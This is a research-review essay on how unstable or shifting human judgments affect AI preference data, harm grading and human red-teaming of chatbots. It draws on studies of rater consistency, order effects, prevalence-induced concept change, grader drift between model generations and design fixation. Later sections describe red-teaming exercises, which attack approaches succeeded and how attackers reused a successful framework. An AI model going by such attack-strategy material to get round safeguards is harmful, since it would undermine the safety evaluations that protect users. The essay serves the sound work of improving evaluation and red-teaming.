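In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT questions. Only one of the answers drew on personal details about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. One would expect stronger preferences to be repeated more often, but with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

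In some of the other 24 comparisons, people may have moved to the middle option, "about the same", rather than reversed their preference. Because the scale had this option, a person who clicked at random on the five options would have favoured the same side 40% of the time, not 50%.

For comparison, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison. But if people often change their own answers after three days, some of the disagreement between raters probably comes from unstable judgments rather than different values.

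Some judgments are more consistent than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two answers were, and later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. This may be because similarity is easier to check against the text than which answer is better.

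Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. PRISM is a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers. They paired very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

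The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which make the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt is more harmful, so raters should score the two differently. The detailed counts imply that in 106 of the 240 cases the rater had given the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score. The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. On those, 17% of raters' score differences exceeded 30 points. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

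In PRISM, some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report, because the content gave no plausible basis for one. They based this classification on the content and the scores, not on what the person had read just before. Someone who scored the greeting 10 after an impressive answer and 100 after a useless one would therefore be classified the same way as someone who clicked at random.

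### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Inconsistency matters more if it pushes ratings in one direction. To test this in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues measured each person's inconsistency by comparing how much their scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of their ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the less consistent half therefore raises the average harm rating.

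Ghafouri and colleagues report that this filtering reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts, but their more detailed account suggests about 11%. They repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 prompts and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts (11%), and draws from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure seems to add the results of two opposite filters. Reversing 11% of verdicts is still a large change for a dataset meant to define what is harmful.

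The filter also may not keep the better raters. PluriHarms contains innocent and plainly harmful versions of the same starting prompt, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm the same score would count as highly consistent, and so might one with a strong exemplar effect, who carries the score of one prompt over to the next similar one. The filter could therefore favour raters who make the error that look-alike cases produce. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

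### Why unstable choices leave room for order effects

A simple calculation connects repeat agreement with the strength of a preference. Suppose a rater chooses A over B with probability p each time, and the two occasions are independent. Leaving ties aside, the chance of making the same choice twice is:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who repeats 68% of their choices, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, may be picking their usual favourite only 80% of the time. If the two choices are independent, such a rater would pick the favourite both times in 64% of cases and the other answer both times in 4%.

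As with the gambler's fallacy, an earlier case should affect raters most when they are least sure. If an earlier case multiplies the odds of choosing answer A by 0.6, a rater who would have chosen A with 80% probability now chooses it with 71% probability. For a rater with a firmer preference, the probability falls only from 98% to 97%.

Low agreement between a rater's first and second choices doesn't by itself show that earlier cases influenced the rater. Even someone who saw only one pair that day might notice a different sentence on the second reading, apply a different criterion, or have learned something in the meantime. High agreement doesn't rule out bias either, because raters who see the same items in the same order both times can be misled in the same way by the same preceding item. To isolate the effect of the preceding item, researchers would have to repeat some items after the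 same predecessor and others after a different one, and compare the two rates of agreement.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people held their preferences. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and some defended the answer they had turned down. That figure includes some swaps that people noticed, since nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards. Participants also agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

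The swaps came after the choice, so they don't measure an order effect, but they raise the possibility of one. Wu cites earlier research on faces in which a false account of a person's choice influenced that person's later choices. A rater who has just defended a long answer they originally rejected might lean towards the longer answer in the next pair, though Wu's experiment did not test this.

### Experiments on what raters see before they choose

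No published experiment appears to have deliberately varied which cases raters see before they compare chatbot answers, though several have varied other parts of the raters' preparation or task.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to this topic. Participants compared short drives through a simple game in which a vehicle collects coins and heads for a goal. People can judge a drive by the points it earned or by how good its decisions were, and the two standards sometimes lead to different choices. The researchers trained people to use one standard, showed them the relevant numbers, or reworded the question. Training and showing the numbers both brought people's choices close to the intended standard, while rewording had a significant effect only in some settings. When people had to apply their training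 to a new game, training in one of the standards no longer had any effect, perhaps because the task had become too tiring.

These results show that preparation can change which option a person prefers, even when the person can see both. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues openly taught their participants a rule, whereas a rater influenced by an earlier case gets no instruction and may not notice the influence.

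Questions can also direct raters' attention without teaching them a rule. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of raters checked each answer for a list of errors and gave it an overall score, while another group gave only the score. The first group's overall scores followed the listed errors more closely. An earlier answer with an invented citation might similarly make a rater look for that fault in the next pair. In the experiment, though, the form directed raters' attention to the errors, rather than an earlier case.

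Without an experiment, it is hard to identify what influences raters even within a single pair of answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the predecessor of the HelpSteer3 dataset, preferences favoured the second answer by 5.1%. The second answer may have made a stronger impression because people read it last, or better models may have written more of the second answers. Randomly assigning answers to positions would distinguish between these explanations, and randomly assigning the cases that raters see earlier would help identify order effects in the same way.

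Existing data from Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly's study of text and speech could show whether a pair was rated differently after a strong pair than after a weak one, because the pair that came before each one varied by chance. However, the sample may be too small to detect a modest effect.

Chen and colleagues propose a more direct experiment. People would first use a stronger or weaker AI system on matched tasks and then judge the same saved pairs of answers. They would choose the better answer in each pair and say whether each answer was acceptable. A delayed follow-up would show how long any effect lasted. This design would test whether the quality of earlier answers changes the standard people apply to the saved ones. To test for an exemplar effect, the researchers would also have to vary how closely the earlier answers resemble the saved ones while keeping the quality of the earlier answers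 the same.

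## People who grade content for harm

People who label posts or chatbot answers for harm usually rate each text on its own, without comparing it to others, so their labels should be among the first places to look for a shifting standard.

### Fifty tweets in a row

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's labels shift as they work through a batch of tweets. Each of 908 people in the United States read 50 tweets and marked whether each one contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. The 3,000 tweets made up 60 batches, and about 15 people labelled each batch. The researchers put the tweets in random order, so if position made no difference, the share of tweets with each label should have stayed level through the batch.

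Annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. These drops are small, given that annotators called about 30% of the tweets hateful and 56% offensive overall. Many annotators label far more than 50 texts, but it is unclear from these data whether the decline would continue or level off.

The evidence for the fall is weaker than the published p-values (below 0.001) suggest. The standard errors match what 44,550 independent labels would give. But everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so each tweet has only one position. If a vicious tweet came early, all 15 of its labels pushed the trend in the same direction. If two people's labels for the same tweet correlate at 0.3, roughly the level of agreement in another hate speech study described below, the standard errors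 should be about 2.3 times as large. The hate speech trend would then be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold for significance, and the offensive language trend about 2.5. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of the randomisation could have caused the slopes.

Because the annotators all saw the tweets in the same order, the cause is also unclear. They may have grown more tired the longer they worked, and overlooked things. They may have become desensitised, reacting less strongly to abuse the more of it they read. Or the later tweets may have looked mild because the ones shortly before them were more severe. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same tweet both early and late, and after different tweets. The regression on the previous label can't replace that comparison, because here each tweet always followed the same one.

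Beck and colleagues tentatively favour fatigue or boredom as the explanation. Carelessness doesn't fit well, though, because someone who clicked "yes" or "no" at random would call half of the tweets hateful, which would push the share up from 30%. Tired annotators would have to lean towards "no", or miss what was hateful about a tweet.

### The layout of the questions

The annotators worked with five different layouts, and comparing these gives another view of the problem. Some people saw both questions on one screen. Others answered them on two successive screens, or went through all 50 tweets with one question and then through the same tweets again with the other. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, an earlier paper on the same data, give the share of tweets that received each label:

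| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

In the two-pass layouts, people used each label less when its question came in the second pass, by 4.6 points for offensive language. Reversing the order of the two screens shown for each tweet made almost no difference to that label, so question order alone doesn't explain the drop. The comparison also avoids the problem of the shared order, because randomly assigned groups answered each question about the same tweets, one group in the first pass and another in the second. But it can't separate fatigue from desensitisation, since by the second pass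 people had already made 50 decisions and read every tweet. The slopes within each pass don't follow a clear pattern either. The hate speech share fell fastest in a second pass, but the offensive language share hardly fell at all in a second pass.

An earlier experiment by the same group, summarised by Kern and colleagues, found that layout alone changed the results by about five to seven points. With both questions on one screen, annotators called 41.3% of tweets hateful and 40.0% offensive. With the questions on separate screens, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4% when hate speech came first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when offensive language came first.

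These differences are larger than the fall over 50 tweets, but they weren't consistent between experiments. The single screen produced the most "offensive" labels in the earlier experiment and the fewest in the later one. A company that changes its labelling form halfway through a project could therefore mistake the form's effect for a change in the texts or graders, and couldn't easily predict the direction of the error.

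### Labelling the same text twice

People change many of their harm labels when asked the same question about the same text again. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked people fluent in German and English to label 96 short texts as hateful or not hateful, then to label them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same label both times in 74.5% of cases. The formula for repeat agreement in the previous section would give this rate if a person chose their usual label 85% of the time. Two different people agreed on 64% of texts, or 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

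Individual rates of self-agreement ranged from 20% to 91.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the person at 20% may have confused the two answers in one of the rounds. Without that person, the average would be about 77%. Agreement was no lower for the half of the texts that reappeared in the other language, or when the gap between rounds was longer. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study of abusive language in which closely supervised experts were much more consistent with themselves, so this much inconsistency isn't inevitable.

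Repeat agreement can't show whether a grader has become stricter or more lenient. A grader who changes ten labels to "hateful" and ten to "not hateful" gets the same score as one who changes twenty to "not hateful", although only the second has become more lenient. The low figure does suggest that many of these texts are borderline for the grader, and earlier cases have the most influence on borderline judgments.

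### When harmful items become rare

Beck's annotators saw tweets from the same mix throughout the batch. Graders at an AI company may see the mix change, because the model they are grading improves. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) studied how such a change affects people's judgments.

In one experiment, 48 Harvard students saw 800 computer-generated faces for half a second each and decided whether each person was a threat. The faces came from a series of 60 that ran gradually from unthreatening to threatening. For some students, half of the faces came from the threatening end throughout. For others, that share fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th and 350th faces and then stayed there. By the end, the second group called ambiguous faces threatening more often than they had at the start, while the first group's judgments did not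 change.

Another experiment came closer to harm grading. Acting as an ethics committee, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, with no time limit. At first a third were unethical, a third ambiguous and a third clearly acceptable. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As the share of unethical proposals fell to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues present the results as curves and regression coefficients, so there is no simple figure for how far the boundary moved.

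They call this effect prevalence-induced concept change. In further experiments, students judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. The category widened even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to stay consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent people. The fitted effect was smallest in the group offered the bonus but still clear. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. Something similar could have happened to Beck's annotators, if they normally see little abuse and then read a batch in which more than half of the tweets seemed offensive.

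Later tests mostly support the finding. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports two successful replications with colours. Findings on social judgments are mixed. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), describe research that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

### Why a category widens or narrows

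By Bayes' rule, a borderline text is less likely to be harmful if harmful texts have become rarer. A grader who takes this into account should label fewer borderline texts harmful, not widen the category. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network to classify numbers as high or low, and its errors were in this direction. When high numbers were rare, it correctly classified only 61% of them, but virtually all of the low ones.

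Parducci's range-frequency theory does predict widening. When the three kinds of proposal were equally common, a typical ambiguous one was worse than about half of the set. When unethical proposals fell to 4% and the other two kinds were equally common, it was worse than about 72%. If rank counts for half of a rating, the proposal would seem 11 points worse on a 100-point scale, even though its text and the range of proposals had not changed. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later study by Levari that supports this account. In that study, the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare items also became more extreme, which kept ambiguous items at about the same relative position.

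Judging a case by comparison with recent ones is often sensible, but not when the standard is meant to stay fixed. In an example from Levari and colleagues, a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start to accept speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer shouldn't count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. A safety grader with a written policy is like the officer, and shouldn't mark milder content as harmful because harmful content has become rarer.

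Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge dots in two sessions of 600 trials and analysed the results from 51 participants. In both sessions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original experiments. When they were told after every dot whether they were right, they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

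Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "yes" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms. The narrowing matches older research on searching for rare targets. In a simulated baggage check, people missed many more weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%.

A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had feedback in their first session did not widen the category in the second, when the feedback stopped. Training with frequent feedback might therefore keep graders from widening their definition of harm for a while, though perhaps by making them too reluctant to call anything harmful.

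### Grading a safer model

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a set of test prompts are clearly harmful, 20% are borderline and the rest are harmless. Graders mark all the clearly harmful answers and 30% of the borderline ones, so the measured harm rate is 36%. The company then releases a safer model, with only 5% clearly harmful answers and the same 20% borderline. The true change is the same in each row of this table, but the measured rate depends on the graders:

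| Graders' standard | Borderline answers marked harmful | Measured harm rate of the safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30% | 11% |
| Wider | 50% | 15% |
| Narrower | 10% | 7% |

A wider standard makes a large improvement look slightly smaller and could hide a small one completely. If a third model cut clearly harmful answers from 5% to 2%, but graders went from marking 30% of borderline answers as harmful to 45%, the measured rate would stay at 11%. The company might conclude that its safety work had stopped helping.

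The narrower standard is more dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is. The error would be worse if graders also began to miss clearly harmful answers, as people missed weapons in the simulated baggage check. The experiments don't show whether a real grading team's standard would become narrower or broader. Graders who never learn the correct label resemble the participants without feedback, but many graders are audited in some way. An audit of a few labels a week is much weaker feedback than being told after every dot whether the answer was right.

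The other items in the queue matter too. If the same people also grade older models, or posts from a website, one safer model barely changes how often they see harm. The kind of failure that remains could matter as much as the number of failures. If the safer model still gives an occasional disastrous answer, graders still sometimes see serious harm, which should limit how far their idea of harm widens. If the worst answers disappear first, borderline ones become the worst that graders see.

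### Repeated exposure

Desensitisation would make graders more lenient as they read more harmful material. Research on misinformation offers some support. An earlier study found that people condemn a falsehood less after seeing it repeatedly, and *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) found the same effect with a larger, updated set of false news headlines.

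That research tested the repetition of particular falsehoods, so the finding applies most directly to graders who see many near-copies of one slogan or attack. It doesn't establish that seeing many different insults makes the next one seem milder. Moral condemnation also differs from a harm label, since a grader may feel less outrage at the tenth copy of a racist joke and still know that the policy forbids it. Similarly, measures of moderators' distress can't replace measures of their labels, because a distressed moderator may still apply the policy consistently.

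Desensitisation and contrast both predict fewer harm labels after a run of abusive texts, but their predictions differ once the run ends. If twenty harmless texts follow, contrast should make a borderline text look harmful again, because the grader is now comparing it with milder texts. A desensitised grader should stay lenient until their reaction to harmful content returns to normal. An experiment could distinguish the two by placing the same borderline texts before the abusive texts, straight after them, and after the harmless texts.

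### Two groups of raters, two generations of models

A shift in standards matters most when an evaluation compares ratings from different times. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) describes the first phase of such an evaluation. A team of 26 red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half with an image, designed to draw out harmful answers. Four models answered every prompt. 17 annotators, who didn't know which model had written an answer, rated the harm from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful").

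In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same prompts to a newer model from each of the four companies, and 12 annotators rated the new answers. They conclude that the GPT and Claude models had become easier to attack, while Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen had become somewhat harder. The table gives shares of all ratings, calculated from the published counts, with the older model first. A default refusal is a generic reply such as "I can't help with that".

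| Models | Any harm (2 to 5) | Moderate harm or worse (3 to 5) | Default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% | 15%, 13% | 63%, 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 11%, 19% | 6%, 8% | 13%, 1% |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 62%, 55% | 53%, 43% | 2%, 1% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 39%, 34% | 31%, 27% | 31%, 40% |

The two phases probably had no annotators in common, because one of the statistical models includes 29 participants, the sum of 17 and 12. Every comparison between an older model and its successor therefore also compares two groups of people. If the second group had also rated some of the first phase's answers, Ford and colleagues could have measured the difference between the groups directly.

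Their statistical models allow for some people being stricter than others. In the main analysis of harm ratings, the standard errors for comparisons between phases are about four times as large as those within the first phase, because one group might have been stricter by chance. But this adjustment doesn't account for causes that affect a whole group. The later annotators might have had different training, or have come to expect more of chatbots, as Arena voters apparently did. They also rated a different set of answers.

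That last difference could matter, because the answers changed much as they did in the invented example of the third model. Between the phases, ratings of moderate harm or worse fell from 26% to 23% of the total, while "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 6% to 11%. The share of ratings of any harm rose only from 33% to 34%. If the annotators were different people, nobody's category can have widened between the phases, but each group may have fitted the scale to the answers it saw. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) discusses this kind of problem in moral psychology, where comparing ratings from separate groups can mislead if each group uses the scale differently.

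The apparent decline in safety could also have occurred without any change in annotators' standards. GPT-4o refused most of the prompts outright, and GPT-5 almost never did. Annotators have little reason to rate a flat refusal as mildly harmful, but a long, cautious answer may contain a questionable sentence. When refusals are excluded, 52% of the ratings for GPT-4o and 27% of those for GPT-5 indicated some harm. That isn't a like-for-like comparison either, because GPT-4o presumably refused many of the most obvious attacks, but it shows how much the apparent decline depends on refusals.

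The finding that harm rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is the conclusion most vulnerable to a shift in annotators' standards. It depends on the line between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", where annotators disagreed most. If only moderate or worse harm is counted, GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o. Claude's rise remains under that stricter count but shrinks from about 8 points to 2.5.

A general change in strictness can't explain the whole pattern, because it should have moved all four families in the same direction. If the second group was stricter, Pixtral and Qwen improved more than the figures show, and if it was more lenient, GPT and Claude worsened more than the figures show. Either way, GPT and Claude got worse relative to the other two. This argument is weaker if only the threshold for mild harm changed, since that would affect models with many borderline answers more than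 the rest.

Comparisons within one model family can be even more reliable. The success rate of attacks with images rose from 9% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, while that of text-only attacks fell from 30% to 26%. The same annotators rated answers to both kinds of attack without knowing which was which, so stricter rating alone could hardly explain why one rate rose and the other fell.

Any difference between the groups should not affect rankings within a phase. Pixtral was far more vulnerable than Claude in both phases, and within each phase the same people rated both models. But they rated very long series of answers. The 34,848 ratings in the second phase are exactly enough for each of the 12 annotators to have rated all 2,904 answers. Any drift in the ratings over such a series would affect all the models equally only if their answers were well mixed.

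The refusal counts are also fairly reliable, because recognising a refusal takes little judgment about harm. They contradict one of the paper's conclusions. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm ratings to Claude refusing most often in both phases, but by their counts GPT-4o refused about five times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5, and Qwen Omni refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

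## Red-teamers and the examples they have seen

Ford and colleagues tested both generations of models on the same set of prompts, which red-teamers had written. If the red-teamers had all been thinking of the same few weaknesses, every later comparison would have missed the others. An earlier example can change how red-teamers score a result, as it can for any grader, but it can also change what they try next. The second kind of error is harder to repair than a wrong label, which someone can correct later, because the data contain no trace of an attack that nobody thought of.

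### Imaginary animals and spill-proof cups

Research on how examples narrow people's ideas, often called design fixation, goes back to a 1991 experiment by Jansson and Smith. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) describes how engineering students and professional designers worked on problems such as a spill-proof disposable cup and a measuring cup for blind people. Those who had seen an example solution were more likely to reproduce its features, even when the features were unsuitable or participants had been told not to use them. They also tended to copy omissions, such as leaving out an overflow device when the example measuring cup had none.

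A designer with a hard problem may copy an example because they can't think of another solution. Smith and colleagues therefore chose tasks with no right answer. In one, 94 students had 20 minutes to invent creatures for a planet like Earth. About half first spent 90 seconds looking at three drawings of creatures, all with four legs, antennae and a tail. On average, 37% of the creatures these students drew had a tail, compared with 15% in the other group, and 17% had antennae, compared with 5%. The difference for four legs (19% and 14%) was not significant. Students in both groups drew about three creatures each, so the examples made the ideas more alike without changing how many there were.

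The effect lasted longer than most of the order effects in rating. In a second experiment, some students did another task for 23 minutes between seeing the creatures and drawing their own. The examples raised the average frequency of the three features from 19% to 42% without the delay, and from 10% to 26% with it. Smith and colleagues found no significant decline in the effect after the delay, but the groups that saw no examples had only 11 and 14 people, so they could easily have missed a decline.

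In a third experiment, Smith and colleagues warned some students that such examples restrict creativity and asked for ideas as different from them as possible. The three features appeared 33% of the time in this group, 25% in a group that saw the examples without the warning, and 16% in a group that saw no examples. The warning clearly didn't help, although with 20 students per group, the rise from 25% to 33% may be due to chance. It also didn't specify which features to avoid, so a student could draw a creature that looked nothing like the examples and still give it a tail.

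A more specific warning might work better. In *Following the wrong footsteps* (2005), some people received a flawed example with instructions to avoid its flaws, and these instructions eliminated the fixation. That conflicts with Jansson and Smith's result, so one can't count on a warning. A specific warning is also hard to write for red-teamers, because the organisers would need to predict which details people will copy.

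Expertise may not protect people either. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* describes experiments by Purcell and colleagues in which fixation occurred only when the example used principles from the designer's own field. Examples can also narrow people's ideas even when people don't copy any part of them. When Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed people examples whose shared features suggested hostility, people's own creations had hostile features that none of the examples contained. Similarly, a red-teamer who has just read several examples of abusive replies might think of new kinds of abuse but never check whether the model leaks private data.

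Examples also have benefits. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies and found that people shown examples produced fewer categories of ideas, but that the ideas were more novel. Ideas that copied the examples more closely tended to be of higher quality. The benefits were larger when people saw fewer and less common examples. Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012), in *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, also conclude in favor of examples. Producing fewer categories of ideas matters more in red-teaming than in design, because a designer needs only one good design.

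### Examples in the instructions

Writing test questions for language models is somewhat like red-teaming, and the crowdworkers who do it usually get instructions that contain examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of such questions. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the instruction examples, such as "How long" at the start of a question, and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the workers' questions.

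Some of that overlap would exist anyway, since "How long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. In the duration task, 68% of the questions began with "How long" with examples and 38% without. In the other task, about who or what a text refers to, 32% of the questions asked for a name with examples and 8% without. With examples, the number of different patterns fell from 10 to 4 in the first task and from 9 to 5 in the second. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the test suggests that the examples caused a large part of the repetition.

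Repetition in the questions affected the models trained on them. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that fitted the pattern, then tested them on questions that did and didn't fit. Across seven datasets, the smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on questions that fitted and 42.2 on the rest. The larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0, but their average leaves out one dataset, DROP, which had by far the widest gap. Without DROP, the smaller models' gap shrinks from 13.7 points to 8.6, so using larger models narrowed the gap less than the averages suggest.

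DROP is also the best evidence that narrow data caused the failures. On DROP questions outside the pattern, a model trained only on questions that fit it scored 31.8, while one trained on the full dataset scored 78.9, so the questions were not too hard for the model. The full dataset was more varied and also 1.6 times as large, but the extra size hardly explains such a difference. These models were small by today's standards, and the results may not carry over to current ones.

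### What human red-teamers repeat

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a large early dataset of human red-teaming, with 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each on average, so one person's habits could shape a noticeable part of the dataset. Some workers wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence and changed only the words in the blanks. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay. Most workers received a fixed sum for every five conversations, so they earned less if they stopped to think of something new. Repetition alone therefore doesn't show that an earlier example had narrowed anyone's thinking.

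The instructions suggested four topics, including stereotypes about other cultures and requests for help with crime. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics when reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks. But the instructions also asked workers to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and many people would have thought of these topics unprompted.

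Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks in their dataset that involved writing computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. Staff also discovered a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. The team could have mentioned code in the instructions, but had chosen to prescribe little to encourage creativity. People who aren't given an example still fall back on examples they already know. Smith and colleagues describe a similar earlier finding by Ward, that people who based their imaginary creatures on particular Earth animals were less inventive.

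In the Korean study *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, the 20 participants received hints on six approaches, and most kept the hints open while they worked. They used a single approach in 37 of their 82 attacks, and it succeeded 70% of the time. They used another suggested approach in only 11 attacks, although 9 of those succeeded. Everyone had the same hints, so the study can't show whether the hints caused participants to favor the first approach.

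Participants also learned from their own successes. Most struggled until one attack worked, then improved quickly, often by keeping its framework and changing the details. Smith and colleagues also describe a similar pattern in an old experiment with water-measuring puzzles, where people who had solved several puzzles by one method kept trying it on a puzzle it didn't suit. Red-teamers have a better reason to persist, since a method that worked once on a chatbot may well work again, but confirming a known weakness leaves them less time to look for others.

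The Korean researchers took their example prompts from unrelated subjects to avoid steering people. Participants said they would have preferred examples on the subject itself, or prompts that had worked for others. Such examples would probably have taught them faster, but would also have given everyone the same starting point.

An earlier attack may also affect the score for the next one. Ganguli's crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and a contrast effect could lower the score they gave a merely rude reply that followed an appalling one. Nobody has tested this, but the scores were uncertain enough to make it possible. Agreement between the attackers and three later reviewers was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among the reviewers alone, with scores reduced to success or failure, was 0.55. The reviewers could swap examples in a shared chat channel, so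 some of their agreement may come from cases they had discussed.

### Coverage and how to count it

Organisers usually try to cover a broad range of risks by choosing a varied group of people. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of earlier exercises, found that teams seemed to know they couldn't explore every risk and picked members who would explore different areas. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI works with outside experts in different fields. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports on an exercise open to any adult living in the United States, which enrolled 457 people, also to broaden coverage.

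A varied team loses some of its advantage if everyone starts from the same examples. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 professional red-teamers first reworked the same three prompts by hand. They then used a tool that suggested attacks from a list of categories, followed by a tool that suggested attacks from the viewpoint of an invented person. Because the order was fixed, ideas from the earlier sessions could have carried over into the last, and comparing the tools can't remove that influence.

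Organisers who count only successes can't see a loss of breadth. Participants in the American exercise tried to produce as many violations as possible, and by that measure the tenth version of one attack is worth as much as the first example of a new kind. Counting the categories with at least one attack is only slightly better. Suppose two teams each make 100 attacks in ten categories. One makes ten in each, while the other makes 82 in one category and two in each of the rest. Both have covered all ten. A standard diversity measure tells them apart:

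effective number of categories = 1 / (p1² + p2² + … + p10²)

Here p1 is the share of attacks in the first category, and so on. The first team scores 10 and the second about 1.5. The measure depends on the list of categories, though, and misses any weakness that the list leaves out. Reviewers often used the label "Other" in Ganguli's sample, even though they had 20 topics to choose from.

### More successes, fewer discoveries

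An example can make an exercise look more productive while it discovers less. Suppose a model has five kinds of weakness, and 20 testers make five attempts each. Without an example, every tester tries each kind once, with a 5% chance of success. An example of one kind doubles the chance of success for that kind, but the tester then spends four attempts on it and only one on another kind, chosen at random. On average, the results would be:

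| What the testers see | Successes in 100 attempts | Kinds of weakness found, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 5 | 3.2 |
| The same example for everyone | 9 | 1.9 |
| A different example for each of five groups | 9 | 4.2 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the distribution of examples matters as much as their number. The last row, which seems to offer both advantages, requires an example of every kind of weakness, but organisers only have examples of the kinds they already know. If the fifth kind is unknown and each tester gets an example of one of the other four, the chance that anyone finds the fifth falls from 64% to 22%. Examples are therefore most useful for measuring how serious a known weakness is, and most harmful when the aim is to find new ones.

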